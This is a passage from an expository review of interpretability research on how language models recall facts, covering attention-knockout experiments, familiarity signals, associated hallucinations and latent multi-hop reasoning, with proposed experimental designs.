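However, a model doesn't necessarily use a signal that researchers can read from it. When Galeone and colleagues pushed the model's internal vectors along the direction that best separated invented from real subjects, it became less likely to say that it didn't know an answer, the opposite of the expected effect. Other interventions have worked as expected. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) reduced the familiarity signal for well-known subjects in Gemma-4-12B, which raised the refusal rate from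 24% to 100%. Increasing the signal for unknown subjects lowered the rate from 73% to zero. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known subjects suppress a default refusal. The changes in attention that Ferrando and colleagues measured are the most relevant evidence here, because these other results concern refusals rather than predictions of facts such as birthplaces.

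### How well does familiarity explain the PrISM results?

The drops from blocking the subject are consistent with an effect of familiarity. They are 80% for well-known subjects, 40% for the obscure real subjects in the guesswork set, and almost nothing for invented ones. The result for the 1,209 CounterFact prompts also fits this explanation. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the subject lowered the average probability by 60%, whereas the drop would be about 46% if the 510 prompts that the cue filters flagged behaved like PrISM's heuristic predictions and all the others like its recalled answers.

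The gap may exist because the model recalled many of the flagged facts even though a cue was available. Alternatively, blocking a real subject may have a large effect even when the model uses a heuristic, in which case PrISM's result for invented subjects would not apply to heuristics in general.

Familiarity can't explain everything, though. The ordinary-text prompts begin with the subjects of Wikipedia articles, some of which are presumably familiar to the model, yet blocking them causes only a 7% drop. A familiar subject therefore matters only if the next word depends on it. This small drop also suggests that the 80% drop isn't mainly a side effect of blocking the first token. Nearly all PrISM prompts begin with the subject, as the ordinary-text prompts do, so such a side effect should appear in both.

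Comparing the two main kinds of heuristic prediction gives better evidence that knockout detects more than familiarity. Saynova and colleagues found that blocking the subject clearly raised the probability of answers with prompt bias and slightly lowered it for answers with name bias. The subjects are invented in both cases, and the difference is in the direction one would expect if a name supports only the answer it suggests.

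This also means that "almost none" in the table is an average of two opposite effects, so it doesn't show that all heuristic predictions ignore the subject.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, found that models can represent and reproduce names of several tokens even if the names never occurred in training. Saynova and colleagues explain the lack of a drop by saying that the model "has no notion of the given subject". The model may have no stored facts about an invented subject, but it can still represent the name.

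### Confident and hesitant predictions

The categories also differ in probability. For their main causal-tracing results, Saynova and colleagues used the most probable predictions in each category. For GPT-2 XL, a sample of 1,000 is about three-quarters of the recall set but only 12% of the heuristic set, so the heuristic predictions they traced have unusually high probabilities for their category.

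When they repeated the analysis with the least probable predictions, late-layer states at the final token had larger effects than before. This weakens their suggestion that a strong effect there may indicate that a model isn't recalling a fact, since it may also indicate that the prediction has low probability.

Saynova and colleagues offer two explanations: their paraphrase test for confident predictions may be too crude, or models may process high- and low-probability predictions differently regardless of category.

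Differences in probability are less likely to explain the contrast in knockout results. Recalled answers tend to have the highest probabilities, which should make their percentage drops smaller, but their drops are the largest. Differences in probability could still distort the comparison between guesses and heuristic predictions.

### Why does blocking a name barely affect name bias?

GPT-2 XL completes "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" with "Japan". The person is invented, and PrISM's filters detected a cue in the name but none in the wording. If the model gets "Japan" from the name, blocking the final token's attention to the name should make that answer much less likely. On average, however, blocking it lowers the probability of such answers only slightly.

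Part of the reason may be that the model can get this information at almost any depth. To recall where a real person was born, it usually has to build up a description of that person over several layers before attention can extract the answer. But it can tell from the spelling that a name sounds Japanese, and Geva and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 XL that link pieces of names directly to nationalities. If the final token can pick up the cue in early, middle and late layers, blocking attention in a window of nine layers leaves 39 others where it can still do so.

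The cue may also reach the final token through the words in between. *From Senses to Decisions* showed that such leakage can completely hide a dependence on video. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) provides a more typical case. A model reads which item is in which box, then has to say, for example, which box the medicine is in. Blocking the final token's attention to "medicine" in layers 11–16 lowered accuracy from 98% to 37%. Blocking attention to only the token after "medicine" lowered it by one percentage point, but blocking attention to both lowered it to 6%. The token after "medicine" carried a partial copy of the information, which made little difference unless attention to "medicine" was also blocked.

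Even with that copy available, blocking the original greatly impaired the model. For leakage alone to explain the name bias result, the other tokens would need a nearly complete copy of the cue. This is possible, since a nationality is much simpler than the contents of several boxes. The 20% drop from blocking the other tokens in heuristic predictions is consistent with leakage, but those tokens also express the relation, so losing that information could also explain the drop.

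Some of the answers may also have come from something other than the name, since PrISM's filter shows only that GPT-2 XL could have used it. Averaging could hide an effect too if a few large rises cancel out many drops.

Causal tracing helps to choose between these explanations because it corrupts the name itself, so the cue can't reach the prediction by another path. In both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the subject's last token mattered more, relative to the final token, for name bias than for prompt bias. This suggests that the models use the name, which favors leakage and repeated access over mislabeling. But the comparison is between averages, so some of the labels could still be wrong.

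To settle whether the model used the name, one could stop every later token from attending to it in all layers. If the probability of "Japan" then fell sharply, the model must have been using the name, and the usual windows were too narrow or blocked too few paths. If the probability stayed high, the answer must have come from the wording. Repeating the test separately for early, middle and late layers would show where the cue moves from the name to later tokens. Saynova and colleagues did not run these tests, and they say that the small effects in the heuristic set need further analysis.

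### Do consistent answers use the same components?

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compares how models answer the same factual questions when asked one at a time and when five related questions are combined into a single request. Most models did worse on the combined version, where accuracy fell from 51% for the first question to 30% for the fifth.

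To look for an internal explanation, they selected 240 facts across four small Qwen models. The models had answered half of the facts correctly in both settings and the other half correctly in only one. For each answer token, the researchers set attention heads and MLP sublayers to zero one at a time to see how much each contributed, then collected the most important ones until these accounted for at least 90% of the token's original score. They compared the resulting sets for the short and long answers:

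overlap = components in both sets / components in either set

The average overlap was 0.316 for facts answered correctly both times and 0.272 for the others. If each set had 50 components, 24 would be shared in the first group and about 21 in the second. The difference is statistically significant but small. A classifier combined this overlap with five other measures, mostly correlations between the components' importance in the two answers. It predicted which group a fact belonged to with 76% accuracy according to the paper's detailed results, or up to 78% according to its summary.

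Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude that consistent answers come from similar internal processes. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that when a model is right in only one setting, its two answers usually contain different words, which may need different components. Comparing consistent correct answers with consistent wrong ones would avoid this problem, but the researchers left out facts that the models got wrong in both settings.

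Consistency also doesn't separate recall from heuristics, since a name gives the same cue in both settings. The study is more relevant to guesswork, which PrISM also identifies by its inconsistency. It used real topics in both groups, so it avoids the contrast between real and invented subjects. Half of the topics came from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and half from the least-viewed, however, and the consistent group may still contain more of the popular ones.

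### A design that would separate recall from familiarity

PrISM compares stored facts about familiar subjects with heuristic predictions about unfamiliar ones. A crossed design would add familiar subjects for which the model hasn't stored the fact and unfamiliar subjects for which it has. The numbers in this table are invented and represent the drop from blocking the subject.

| | Fact stored | Fact not stored |
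|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | 80% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar subject | 20% | 5% |

PrISM's comparison corresponds to the 80% and the 5%, a difference of 75 percentage points. With all four values, we can divide this difference into two parts:

effect of storage = ((80 − 70) + (20 − 5)) / 2 = 12.5

effect of familiarity = ((80 − 20) + (70 − 5)) / 2 = 62.5

In this example, most of the difference comes from familiarity, so knockout would be a poor test for recall. If both values in the right-hand column were 5%, storage would have an effect of 45 points and familiarity an effect of 30, so knockout would detect recall, though mainly for familiar subjects. We can't tell from the current results which case is closer to the truth.

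The most reliable way to fill the four cells is to control what a model learns:

1. Invent people whose names sound Japanese, French, Swedish and so on, and assign their birthplaces at random, so that a name suggests the right country for some people and the wrong one for others.
2. Write many training texts about half of the people and only a few about the rest, which makes some subjects more familiar than others.
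3. State the birthplace in the texts about half of each group. For the other half, replace it with an unrelated detail of similar length.
4. Train a model on these texts and ask where each person was born, using several wordings.
5. Compare answers that name the same countries equally often and have similar starting probabilities.

Assigning birthplaces at random is important because it gives some people names that, like Daniel Ceccaldi's, suggest the wrong answer. If the model correctly says that a person with a Japanese-sounding name was born in Portugal, it can't have relied on the name. If it says "Japan" for an equally familiar person whose birthplace the texts never gave, it probably relied on the name. The experiment would also have to check that the model can learn a birthplace from only a few texts, because otherwise the cell for stored facts about unfamiliar subjects would be empty.

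The knockout experiment should leave the prompt's first token unblocked and measure changes in both the answer's score and its probability. It should also include the version that blocks every path from the subject. Otherwise, predictions based on name bias might again appear not to depend on the name.

For existing models, researchers need another way to estimate familiarity. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) counted how often facts occurred in the public training data of the model OLMo, and found that this count strongly predicts whether the model recalls a fact. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) shows that when the data is private, researchers can use a model's internal representation of a relation to estimate roughly how often a term occurred.

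Page views are an unreliable substitute, because two subjects with equal page views can differ in familiarity, depending on the model. In a test with 1,200 real Polish subjects, Brzezinka found that the familiarity signal rose with page views in models adapted to Polish, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57, but the correlation was at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3.

Researchers may also be able to change familiarity directly while keeping the prompt the same. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one person, place or organization. Reversing the activity of the Barack Obama neuron reduced a measure of recall about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Similar interventions selectively impaired recall for 131 of the 200 popular subjects they tested.

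A researcher could suppress such a neuron for a real person with a revealing name and check whether the model then relies on the name. If the answer stayed the same but blocking the subject had less effect, the same prompt and answer would show two patterns of information flow. Suppressing the neuron removes access to stored facts as well as familiarity, so this test would complement the crossed design but couldn't replace it. Yona and colleagues found weaker and less consistent effects in the other models they tested, so for now the method is mainly limited to Qwen2.5-7B.

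## Can a false or shortcut answer take the same route as a recalled fact?

A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". This is false, because he was born in Honolulu, but he lived and worked in Chicago for years, so training text often mentions the two together. The model has to use information about Obama to produce "Chicago", so blocking attention to his name could lower the probability of this false answer as much as it would for a true one.

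Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call such an error an associated hallucination, meaning a false answer that depends strongly on what the model has learned about the subject. Their contrasting example is "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model with no information about Johnston might complete with "Portland". They call this an unassociated hallucination. (Their example of a true statement based on the same association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself wrong. He taught there.)

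Whereas Geva and colleagues had studied only correct answers, Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions and kept the wrong answers too.

### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

The questions are about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Cheang and colleagues left out places, because a city and a country could both be right, and citizenship, because a model can often guess it from a name. The Obama example is therefore an illustration from outside their data. A surname still suggests part of a father's name, but usually not enough to identify him.

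For each answer, the researchers blocked attention to the subject and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Saynova and colleagues had measured the change in the probability of one answer. Cheang and colleagues instead used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two whole distributions are. If P is the normal distribution, Q is the blocked one and M is their average, then:

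M = (P + Q) / 2

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σₜ P(t) · log₂(P(t) / M(t)) + ½ Σₜ Q(t) · log₂(Q(t) / M(t))

The sums run over all tokens t. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. Suppose the model normally gives "Chicago" 80% and "London" 20%, and blocking attention to Obama swaps these probabilities. Each city averages 50% across the two distributions, and the divergence is 0.8 · log₂(1.6) + 0.2 · log₂(0.4), or about 0.28.

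Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for correct answers as their threshold. They labeled an error "associated" if its divergence was above the threshold and "unassociated" otherwise.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated. The threshold was the average, which is fairly high, since many correct answers must also fall below it. A lower threshold would have classified more errors as associated.

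### What correct answers and associated errors have in common

The researchers then intervened at each depth of the model by corrupting the subject's vectors, blocking the final token's attention to the subject in windows of five layers, or corrupting the final token's vector. In LLaMA, the same positions and layers mattered to a similar degree for correct answers and associated errors. All three interventions had much weaker effects on unassociated errors.

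Associated errors also resembled correct answers in measurements of the undisturbed model. The subject's vectors were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in layers 10–15. In the middle layers, attention carried a larger contribution from the subject to the final token for correct answers and associated errors than for unassociated errors.

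Cheang and colleagues also compared the final token's vectors within each group using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In early layers the similarity was about 0.9 in every group, because the prompts share most of their wording. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. The final token's vector seems to keep reflecting the prompt's wording when little information arrives from the subject.

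If correct answers and associated errors look alike inside the model, it should be hard to detect the errors from internal signals. To test this, the researchers trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, then tested them on 200 of each. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 is chance. These are the results for LLaMA:

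| Signal used by the detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the final token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the final token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The attention row is the most relevant to knockout experiments. The amount of attention to the subject separates correct answers from unassociated errors very well, but hardly separates them from associated errors. The same was true for Mistral.

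Still, 0.69 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72) is better than chance, so the final token's vector contains some information that distinguishes true answers from associated errors. It contains far too little for a reliable detector.

Cheang and colleagues tried to detect errors by sampling five answers to each question and scoring how well they agreed. In LLaMA, this detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.84, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.62. A model that associates Obama with Chicago will tend to say "Chicago" every time, so its answers agree even when they're wrong.

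The researchers also tried to train LLaMA to refuse questions it would get wrong and answer the rest. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. But it refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it wrongly refused among questions it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors.

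### How much of the similarity comes from the sorting?

Part of the result is circular. Cheang and colleagues chose the associated errors because blocking attention to the subject strongly affected them, so the effect in the attention experiment was bound to be large. They acknowledge this and point to the other two interventions as independent support.

Those interventions are only partly independent. Attention passes on what the subject's vectors contain, so an answer that changes when the final token can't attend to the subject will probably also change when those vectors are corrupted. Corrupting the final token is a more independent test, but another property of the divergence could make the two groups look alike.

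The divergence depends heavily on the model's confidence. Suppose blocking the subject lowers one answer's probability from 80% to 20% and another's from 8% to 2%, and a single other token always has the remaining probability. Both answers lose three-quarters of their probability, but the divergence is 0.28 for the first and about 0.015 for the second. Sorting by divergence therefore selects confident errors, which may be one reason the answer's probability couldn't separate associated errors from correct answers.

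The divergence also doesn't show whether blocking the subject made an answer more or less likely. A rise from 20% to 80% and a fall from 80% to 20% both give 0.28. Saynova and colleagues found that blocking the subject tends to raise the probability of answers with prompt bias. A wrong answer with prompt bias could therefore count as associated even though information about the subject was making it less likely. Checking whether the probability of the model's own answer rose or fell would catch these cases.

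The two kinds of error also differ in how well known their subjects are. Among the subjects with the fewest page views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among those with the most, 34% were unassociated errors, 14% were associated errors, and 52% were correct. Page views alone separated unassociated errors from correct answers nearly as well as the best internal signal did. Much of the contrast between the two kinds of error could therefore come from comparing obscure people with well-known ones. PrISM's comparison of recalled answers with invented subjects has the same problem.

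Correct answers and associated errors both mostly concern well-known people, so familiarity matters less when comparing them. The main difference is whether the answer is true, which makes this the more useful comparison for testing knockout.

Cheang and colleagues also did not divide the correct answers into recall and luck. If they had applied the same threshold to the correct answers, those below the average would have formed a separate group, possibly with some guesses in it. Lucky guesses should be rare for dates of birth and names of parents, so this is a smaller problem here than it would be for countries.

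Despite these objections, the results still show that a large effect from blocking the subject doesn't imply that the model has recalled the fact. The sorting ensured that every associated error depended strongly on the subject, but not that any such errors would exist. LLaMA gave 1,406 false answers whose distributions shifted more than those of the average correct answer, though some of these may be prompt-bias cases.

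### Errors with a planted cause

Researchers can avoid the circularity by deciding in advance which association a model will learn. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a university and an employer, and linked surnames to particular attributes. With probability ρ, which they controlled, a person's attribute followed from the surname, and otherwise they drew it at random. At ρ = 0.9, a model could get the attribute right for at least 90% of people from the surname alone.

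The researchers trained small GPT-2-like models on texts about half of the people and tested detection on people the models had never seen. The detectors used several measures of uncertainty, attention scores and the model's internal vectors. Some worked well when surnames carried no information, but all of them got worse as ρ increased, and at ρ = 0.9 most were no longer useful. The same happened when the researchers added the invented people to an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model.

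The errors come from the training data, so this result doesn't depend on a knockout threshold. It supports the claim that a learned association can make a false answer hard to recognize from the model's internals. However, the association is with a surname rather than a particular person, so these errors are closer to name bias than to the Obama example. Wang and colleagues didn't trace information flow, so we don't know whether the planted errors would have passed Cheang and colleagues' threshold.

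As ρ increased, the models also answered fewer questions correctly about people from the training texts, and models with a billion parameters did no better in this respect than smaller ones. Perhaps the models stored fewer individual facts because the surname was usually enough. Or they may have stored the facts but answered from the surname anyway. The accuracy scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

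For existing models, nobody knows ρ, so Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. They counted the articles that mention the entities in a question and those that mention the entities in the model's answer, then calculated:

J = articles that mention both / articles that mention at least one

J is the number of articles that mention both terms divided by the number that mention at least one. If Obama appeared in 1,000 articles, Chicago in 5,000, and both in 400, J would be 400 / 5,600, or about 0.07. GPT-5 and three open models answered questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, ten times each. When J was higher, the models were more confident and repeated the same answer more often. In the two models where the researchers could examine internal signals, detectors got worse at separating right from wrong answers as J increased, and most were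 barely better than chance in the group with the highest J.

Frequent co-occurrence can also reflect a fact the model has learned well, which would explain some of the extra confidence. But that doesn't easily explain why wrong answers became harder to detect.

### Did the model have the right answer available?

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied why a model misses the true answer, whereas associated hallucinations concern the source of the false one. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, they proposed that a model can fail at either of two stages. It may not add enough information about the subject in its early layers (an enrichment failure), or it may add the information but attention in later layers picks the wrong attribute (an extraction failure).

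To tell extraction failures from enrichment failures, they applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If the true answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary (the first 320 tokens for Llama 2) in at least one layer, they assumed that the model had the information and counted the error as an extraction failure. Otherwise, they counted it as an enrichment failure.

| Model | Share of questions answered correctly | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
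|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

For the vast majority of correct answers, the true answer reached the top 1%, so the test rarely misses information that the model goes on to use. But it may often detect information that isn't there. If each of Llama 2's 32 layers ranked the tokens at random and independently, the true answer would reach the top 1% at least once in about 28% of cases. Real layers are neither random nor independent, but some of the failures classed as extraction failures could still be enrichment failures.

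Yu and colleagues also took the most likely capitalized token as the model's answer, even when the model ranked another token higher. Some of the errors may therefore be answers the model would not have given.

They tested the distinction with a variant of causal tracing. They added noise to the subject until the model moved toward the true answer, then copied single outputs from that run into the original run. Early MLP outputs at the subject made the most difference for enrichment failures, and late attention outputs at the final token made the most difference for extraction failures. This agrees with the logit-lens results. But noise can't supply a fact that the model lacks, so when it helps the true answer, it has probably weakened a competing association.

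Extraction failures look more like the Obama example. Yu and colleagues roughly measured the association between a subject and an answer by taking the inner product of the model's initial vectors for the two. It averaged 1.69 for the false answer and 1.17 for the true one in extraction failures, but only 0.81 and 0.47 in enrichment failures. Extraction failures were also easier to correct, since 55% of the noise samples made the model prefer the true answer, compared with 14% for enrichment failures.

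The evidence on confidence is less clear. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when enrichment fails, but they report higher average uncertainty for extraction failures (4.76) than for enrichment failures (4.54).

Associated hallucinations and extraction failures overlap, but an error can be one without being the other. Suppose a model has learned that Obama lived in Chicago but has never learned where he was born. If it gives "Chicago" as his birthplace, that answer would depend strongly on Obama even though "Honolulu" was never available, so the error would be associated and an enrichment failure. If the model had stored Honolulu but attention selected Chicago instead, the error would be associated and an extraction failure. Blocking attention to Obama could have the same effect in both cases.

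Yu and colleagues counted 78% of Llama 2's errors as extraction failures, and Cheang and colleagues counted 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's as associated. These shares can't be compared either, because the two studies used different models, relations and definitions.

### Right answers to two-step questions

A model can also use the subject to answer correctly without recalling the facts that the question requires. Suppose we ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. To work this out, the model has to recall her birth year and then the host of the 1984 Games. But Johansson is American, so a model that links her name to the United States can answer correctly without recalling either fact.

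Blocking attention to "Scarlett Johansson" would lower the probability of "United States" whether the model recalled the fact or used a looser association with the subject. A large drop therefore shows that the answer relied on the subject, but not that the model recalled the fact.

Researchers can exclude this shortcut by removing every question whose first subject and final answer appear together in any training document. They would have to remove the Johansson question, since many documents mention both her and the United States. This method requires access to the training text or a good substitute. It also doesn't exclude guesses based on the question's wording. The United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country, so a model might name it regardless of whom the question is about.

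Another approach is to write questions whose parts are unrelated. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asks, for example, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year you get by adding the atomic number of rubidium to 1900. Rubidium's atomic number is 37, and the winner in 1937 was Roger Martin du Gard, whom few texts are likely to mention together with rubidium. Greenblatt chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. The questions also avoid phrases such as "17th US president", which are so closely tied to one person that they hardly count as a separate step.

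Models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. This table shows how often they were right.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Shortcuts therefore can't explain all correct answers to two-step questions, at least in stronger models. The results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 after the question, which give the model more positions to compute with before it answers. Without these numbers, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-step questions correctly and Opus 4 answered 17%.

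The Gemini result is less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the answer for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning didn't appear in the output. These models are also closed, so outside researchers can't use knockout to find out how they combine the facts.

### When the final answer appears before the intermediate one

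In open models, researchers can look for the intermediate answer directly. If a model works through the Johansson question step by step, "1984" should appear in an earlier layer than "United States". Several earlier studies found this order in two-step questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-J and LLaMA-3-8B on questions with two, three or four steps to see whether the order also holds for longer questions.

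Liu and colleagues read the models' vectors with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector from the original question in place of the last word of another prompt. That prompt consists of short descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and the model continues the pattern by describing whatever the inserted vector represents. They recorded the earliest layer at which each intermediate answer and the final answer appeared in the model's descriptions.

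For two-step questions that LLaMA answered correctly, the intermediate answer first appeared at the subject in layer 4.6 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last token in layer 10.1. For four-step questions, the order reversed, with the first intermediate answer appearing in layer 5.6 and the final answer in layer 4.2. The researchers call this layer-order inversion.

Individual questions vary a lot around these averages. Among LLaMA's questions where both answers could be read, the final answer came first in 37% of those with two steps, 46% of those with three and 70% of those with four. In GPT-J, the final answer came later on average even for four-step questions, but the model answered only 42 of those correctly.

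An early appearance doesn't always mean the model has found the answer. Liu and colleagues warn that vectors from early layers can produce random descriptions, which often mention common countries and cities. They removed the descriptions least related to the question and still found the inversion in LLaMA's four-step questions, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to as little as 0.2, depending on the filter. The last token has also received information from most of the question by then, so if the question asks for a country, a country may appear there because of the wording alone.

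To explain the inversion, Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can reach the answer by several paths at once. Leaving out the less important ones, they write the probability of the answer to a two-step question roughly as:

P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise) · P(step 1) · P(step 2) + P(direct) · P(answer | direct)

The first term is the path through the intermediate answer, and the second is direct recall from the context. Suppose the stepwise path has a weight of 0.5 and each step succeeds with a probability of 0.8, while the direct path has a weight of 0.3 and succeeds with a probability of 0.5. For a two-step question, the stepwise path contributes 0.32 and the direct path contributes 0.15, so the direct path's share is about a third of the total. With four steps, the stepwise path's contribution falls to 0.20 and the direct path's share rises to 42%. The model would then rely more on direct associations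 for longer questions, even if nothing else in it changed.

An intervention gave this idea some support. The researchers ran each question with noise added to the subject, then copied single states from that run into the normal one and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. Early-layer states at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject in GPT-J, especially for longer questions, but much less in LLaMA, the stronger model. Liu and colleagues compare the early signal at the end of the question to intuition, because it can influence the final choice without taking part in the earlier steps.

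They also use it to explain shortcuts, which they define as cases where a model answers a multi-step question correctly but gets one of the individual facts wrong. However, they didn't examine any such cases. Their correct group contains only questions where the model also knew every individual fact, and their other two groups contain only wrong answers. The experiments therefore show that final answers can appear early when the model has all the facts it needs, but the link to shortcuts remains an interpretation.

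Researchers have used attention knockout to block the last token's attention in early layers. When this harms an answer, they have taken it as evidence that the intermediate answer couldn't reach the last token. Liu and colleagues suggest that the block may instead weaken direct recall of the final answer. Performance would drop under either explanation, so the drop doesn't show which is correct.

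Both models sometimes failed multi-step questions even when they knew every fact needed. LLaMA knew all the facts for 1,029 two-step questions but failed on 420 of them, or 41%. For four-step questions, the failure rate was 59%. In these failures, later answers appeared less often in early layers, and the final answer often did not stand out at the last token, even in deep layers. Liu and colleagues attribute the errors to insufficient recall and insufficient extraction, which resemble the two stages Yu and colleagues had proposed for single facts.

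### Testing whether the model uses the intermediate answer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on randomly generated facts about symbols. One fact might be that relation r₁ leads from entity A to entity B, and another that r₂ leads from B to C. A two-step question then gives the model A, r₁ and r₂, and the model has to answer C. Because the researchers paired the entities at random, the model has no natural association between A and C to exploit.

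The training data included every individual fact but only some two-step combinations. The model eventually answered new combinations perfectly when both facts had appeared in other two-step questions. When only the second fact had appeared in such questions, accuracy rose later and only partially. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

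Zhang and colleagues traced this failure to the upper layers. When the model recalled a single fact, the lower layers retrieved the answer and the upper layers only converted it into an output, so the upper layers never learned to apply that fact to an intermediate answer formed inside the model. Running the same set of layers twice largely solved the problem, because layers that had learned a fact could then use it in either step. This suggests that a model can store the fact about Johansson and the one about the Olympics but be unable to combine them without writing out its reasoning. In that case, "United States" would have to come from a shortcut or a guess.

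The researchers also tested whether the model used the intermediate answer, B, which was readable at the position of r₁ by layer 5. They replaced the vector there with one from a different fact that also leads to B, and checked whether the model still answered C. Early in training, it usually didn't. The success rate then rose along with accuracy on new two-step questions, which suggests that the model had learned to represent B the same way whichever fact it came from. Replacing the vector with random noise made the model fail, so its answer depended on that position.

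A similar exchange could expose the shortcut in the Johansson question. A researcher would replace the vector that represents 1984 with one for 1992, when Barcelona hosted the Games. If the answer changed to "Spain", the model must have been using the year. If the answer stayed "United States" and the replacement had removed every trace of 1984, the model was probably relying on her nationality or on the wording. A prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" has no intermediate answer to exchange, so for single facts researchers need another way to distinguish the stored fact from a looser association with the subject.
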